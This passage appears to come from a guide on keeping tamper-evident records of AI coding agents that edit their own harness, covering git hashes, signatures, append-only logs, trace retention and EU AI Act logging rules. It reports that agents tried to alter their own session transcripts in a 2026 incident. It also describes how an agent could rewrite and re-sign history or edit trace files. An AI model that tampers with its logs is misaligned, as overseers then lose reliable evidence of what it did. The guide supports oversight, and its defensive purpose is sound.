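The first command downloads the notes into an existing copy. The second makes a new copy, called a mirror, with every branch, note and hidden reference that the server offers, and the third packs the mirror into one dated file. The dated file matters because if someone replaces a branch on the server, the next update replaces it in the mirror too.

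Teams also remove text on purpose. Suppose the June session trace contains a database password. The team should change the password first, since others may already have copied it, and then replace only the password in the trace with a marker such as "password removed, 3 July". Without a marker, an overseer could mistake the gap for tampering. Deleting the whole trace would destroy the evidence of the hang and the failing test.

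Removing a password from a commit gives that commit and every later one a new identifier, so any trailer, note or trace record that cites an old identifier no longer matches a commit in the rewritten history. The usual tool for this, git filter-repo, writes a list that matches old identifiers to new ones. The team should keep this list with its other records.

### What a commit hash guarantees

A commit's identifier is a hash, a short code that Git computes from the commit's contents. For commit $i$,

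$$h_i = H(\text{files}_i,\ \text{message}_i,\ \text{names and dates}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing a single message from June changes the identifier of every later commit. An overseer who wrote down the newest identifier in September can therefore check the entire history up to that point with one command:

```
$ git merge-base --is-ancestor (saved identifier) HEAD && echo intact
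```

Without a saved identifier to compare against, a replaced history looks intact. Its hashes are consistent with each other, and nothing in it shows that an older history existed.

Public projects occasionally replace commits in their history. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, compared successive copies of 111 million repositories in Software Heritage, an archive that keeps earlier states. In 1.22 million of them, or 1.1%, at least one commit had disappeared between copies. The true number is probably higher, because the archive misses commits that are added and removed between two visits. Many of the alterations were routine, with 37.6% on pull request branches, which developers often tidy before merging.

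The alterations that matter most here change a commit's message or other details but not its code. Rapaport and colleagues found about 1.16 million commits that had been replaced by commits with identical files but different details, and the message had changed in about 691,000 of them. An overseer of a public project can look for the earlier message in Software Heritage, or use the team's tool, GitHistorian, to list what changed. A private project needs to keep dated copies of its own history.

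A hash also can't show whether a commit message is accurate, because Git doesn't check whether the stated reason is true before computing the hash.

A hash also can't distinguish between edits that produce the same contents. If the agent deleted the 60-second rule in August and restored it in September, the instruction file could have the same hash before the deletion and after the restoration, even though the September edit had its own reason. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, handle a related problem by giving every version of an agent a new sequence number, even if its contents match an earlier version exactly. They do this to stop a restored agent from regaining withdrawn permissions, but the same numbering would keep the June and September reasons separate.

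Nobody can reconstruct a transcript from its hash, so Gertler and colleagues want the owner to keep the original data for every hash and make it available to authorised auditors.

### Signatures and append-only logs

A digital signature ties a commit to whoever holds a secret key. Anyone who alters a signed commit invalidates the signature and can't make a new one without the key. This helps only if the agent can't use the key, because an agent that signs its own commits could replace one and sign the replacement. A signature is better evidence if it comes from the person who approved the change or from a server that the agent doesn't control. Even then, the signature shows only that the signer accepted the text, and the signer may never have checked the reason given for the change.

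An append-only log adds evidence of order and time. Each entry $e_i$ extends a chain of hashes:

$$L_i = H(L_{i-1}, e_i)$$

If someone outside the project regularly receives the latest value $L_i$, nobody can change or remove an earlier entry without causing a mismatch. The log can hold just the hash of each record, so the text stays private.

Recording a file's hash is most useful for anything an agent should write before it knows the result. Li and colleagues wrote their predictions for 96 runs to files and recorded the files' hashes before the runs started. An agent could do the same with a change manifest, and nobody could later adjust the prediction to fit the test scores without changing the hash. The team recorded the hashes in its own project log, so readers have to trust that log's dates. Using an outside log would avoid this.

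The harness could also send the hash of the agent's 14:52 note to such a log. Any later change to the note's time or wording would then be detectable, but the note could still be incomplete.

Gertler and colleagues point out that protected storage can't show that the log captured every event, or that a recorded command is the one that ran. They recommend recording each change at the point where it takes effect, numbering the entries so that gaps are visible, and comparing the log with an independent reading of the configuration. A small program under a separate account could hash the instruction files every hour. A hash with no matching log entry would reveal an unrecorded edit.

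Missing records matter most to an overseer who is looking for a pattern. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a sequence of change records, with details of how the system chose each change, can reveal whether changes that each looked sensible add up to drift. If the record of one weakened check is missing, the remaining edits may look unrelated.

### Keeping the trace out of the agent's reach

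A session trace stops being independent evidence if the agent can edit the file afterwards. An agent on a developer's machine often runs under the developer's own account, so unless something restricts it, it can change any file the developer can, including its session logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to alter their own transcripts in a 2026 incident that the research organisation METR investigated with Redwood Research. An agent can also destroy evidence without meaning to, for example by deleting old logs to free disk space.

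The remedy is for the harness to send each event to another machine or account as it happens, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent may still read the log, which it must do to cite line numbers in a commit message. Only a person can delete entries, and the system logs each deletion.

Zhu and Wang build their design on the same separation. The agent can't modify the registry of versions, the ledger of permissions or the software that controls protected actions. Its report can count as evidence, but it can't put a new version into service. Zhu and Wang also judge whether two sources are independent by who controls them, so approvals from two programs the agent controls don't count as independent, even if the programs have different names. By that standard, a subagent that confirms the reason for the 60-second rule adds no independent support.

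Their prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases, in each of two setups. The tests covered permission to act, not whether a log was complete. The guarantees hold only if every protected action passes through the controls. The prototype also doesn't verify who is calling it, which a real deployment would have to do.

Gertler and colleagues propose a log that records each harness change's old and new values, who requested and authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. Claude Code does not appear to produce such a log, based on its documentation, but an overseer could reconstruct part of one from diffs, session logs and permission events.

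### Storage, privacy and how long to keep traces

Storage is rarely the main cost. Suppose an agent runs 50 sessions a day and each trace takes up two megabytes. A year of traces comes to about 37 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Sharing traces is harder. Li and colleagues left about 18 gigabytes of game logs, candidate harnesses and state files out of their supplementary material. A team should keep bulky traces off the ordinary branches of its main repository, because everyone who clones the repository would download them.

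Privacy is a bigger problem, because traces contain whatever developers typed and whatever the agent's commands printed, which may include customers' data. The team couldn't delete any of this from an append-only log of full transcripts. Keeping only hashes in that log and the text in ordinary storage solves most of the problem, since the team can then delete a transcript and still show that it existed. Short or predictable text needs a random value added before hashing, or someone could guess the text and confirm the guess by hashing it.

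Ding and colleagues note that a deleted record can survive in material an agent derived from it, such as a summary, so deletion has to cover that material too. Their survey of 435 works found that research focuses more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to govern, recover or give it up.

Most sessions never touch the harness, so a team could delete their traces after a few weeks. If a session changed the harness, its full trace is worth keeping for as long as the change is in force. Keeping only the lines the agent cited would save space but could lose the failing test. The traces of any earlier sessions the agent cited are worth keeping too.

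### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's logging requirement for high-risk AI systems does not apply yet. When it does, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", and support monitoring once the system is in use.

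The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone these duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The provision doesn't specify whether an agent's edits to its own harness could count as a significant design change.

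According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, once the duties apply, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The online guide *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system. Article 18 of the Act sets a ten-year period for technical documentation.

A coding agent that maintains a company's payment software would probably not count as high-risk, so these requirements may not apply to the 60-second rule. Even where they do, Article 12 covers events, so a log entry showing that the instruction file changed at 14:52 could help to identify a modification but wouldn't explain it. Gertler and colleagues reviewed laws in the EU, Colorado, California and South Korea and found none that prescribes a common record of the harness and its changes. Technical standards that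 could fill in the details are late, and until they arrive, the *Records guide* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, offers non-binding advice.

Six months would be a short time to keep records of why an agent changed its harness. A provider that kept traces only for that legal minimum could delete the trace of the 11 June session on 11 December, while the rule it explains might stay in the instruction file for years.
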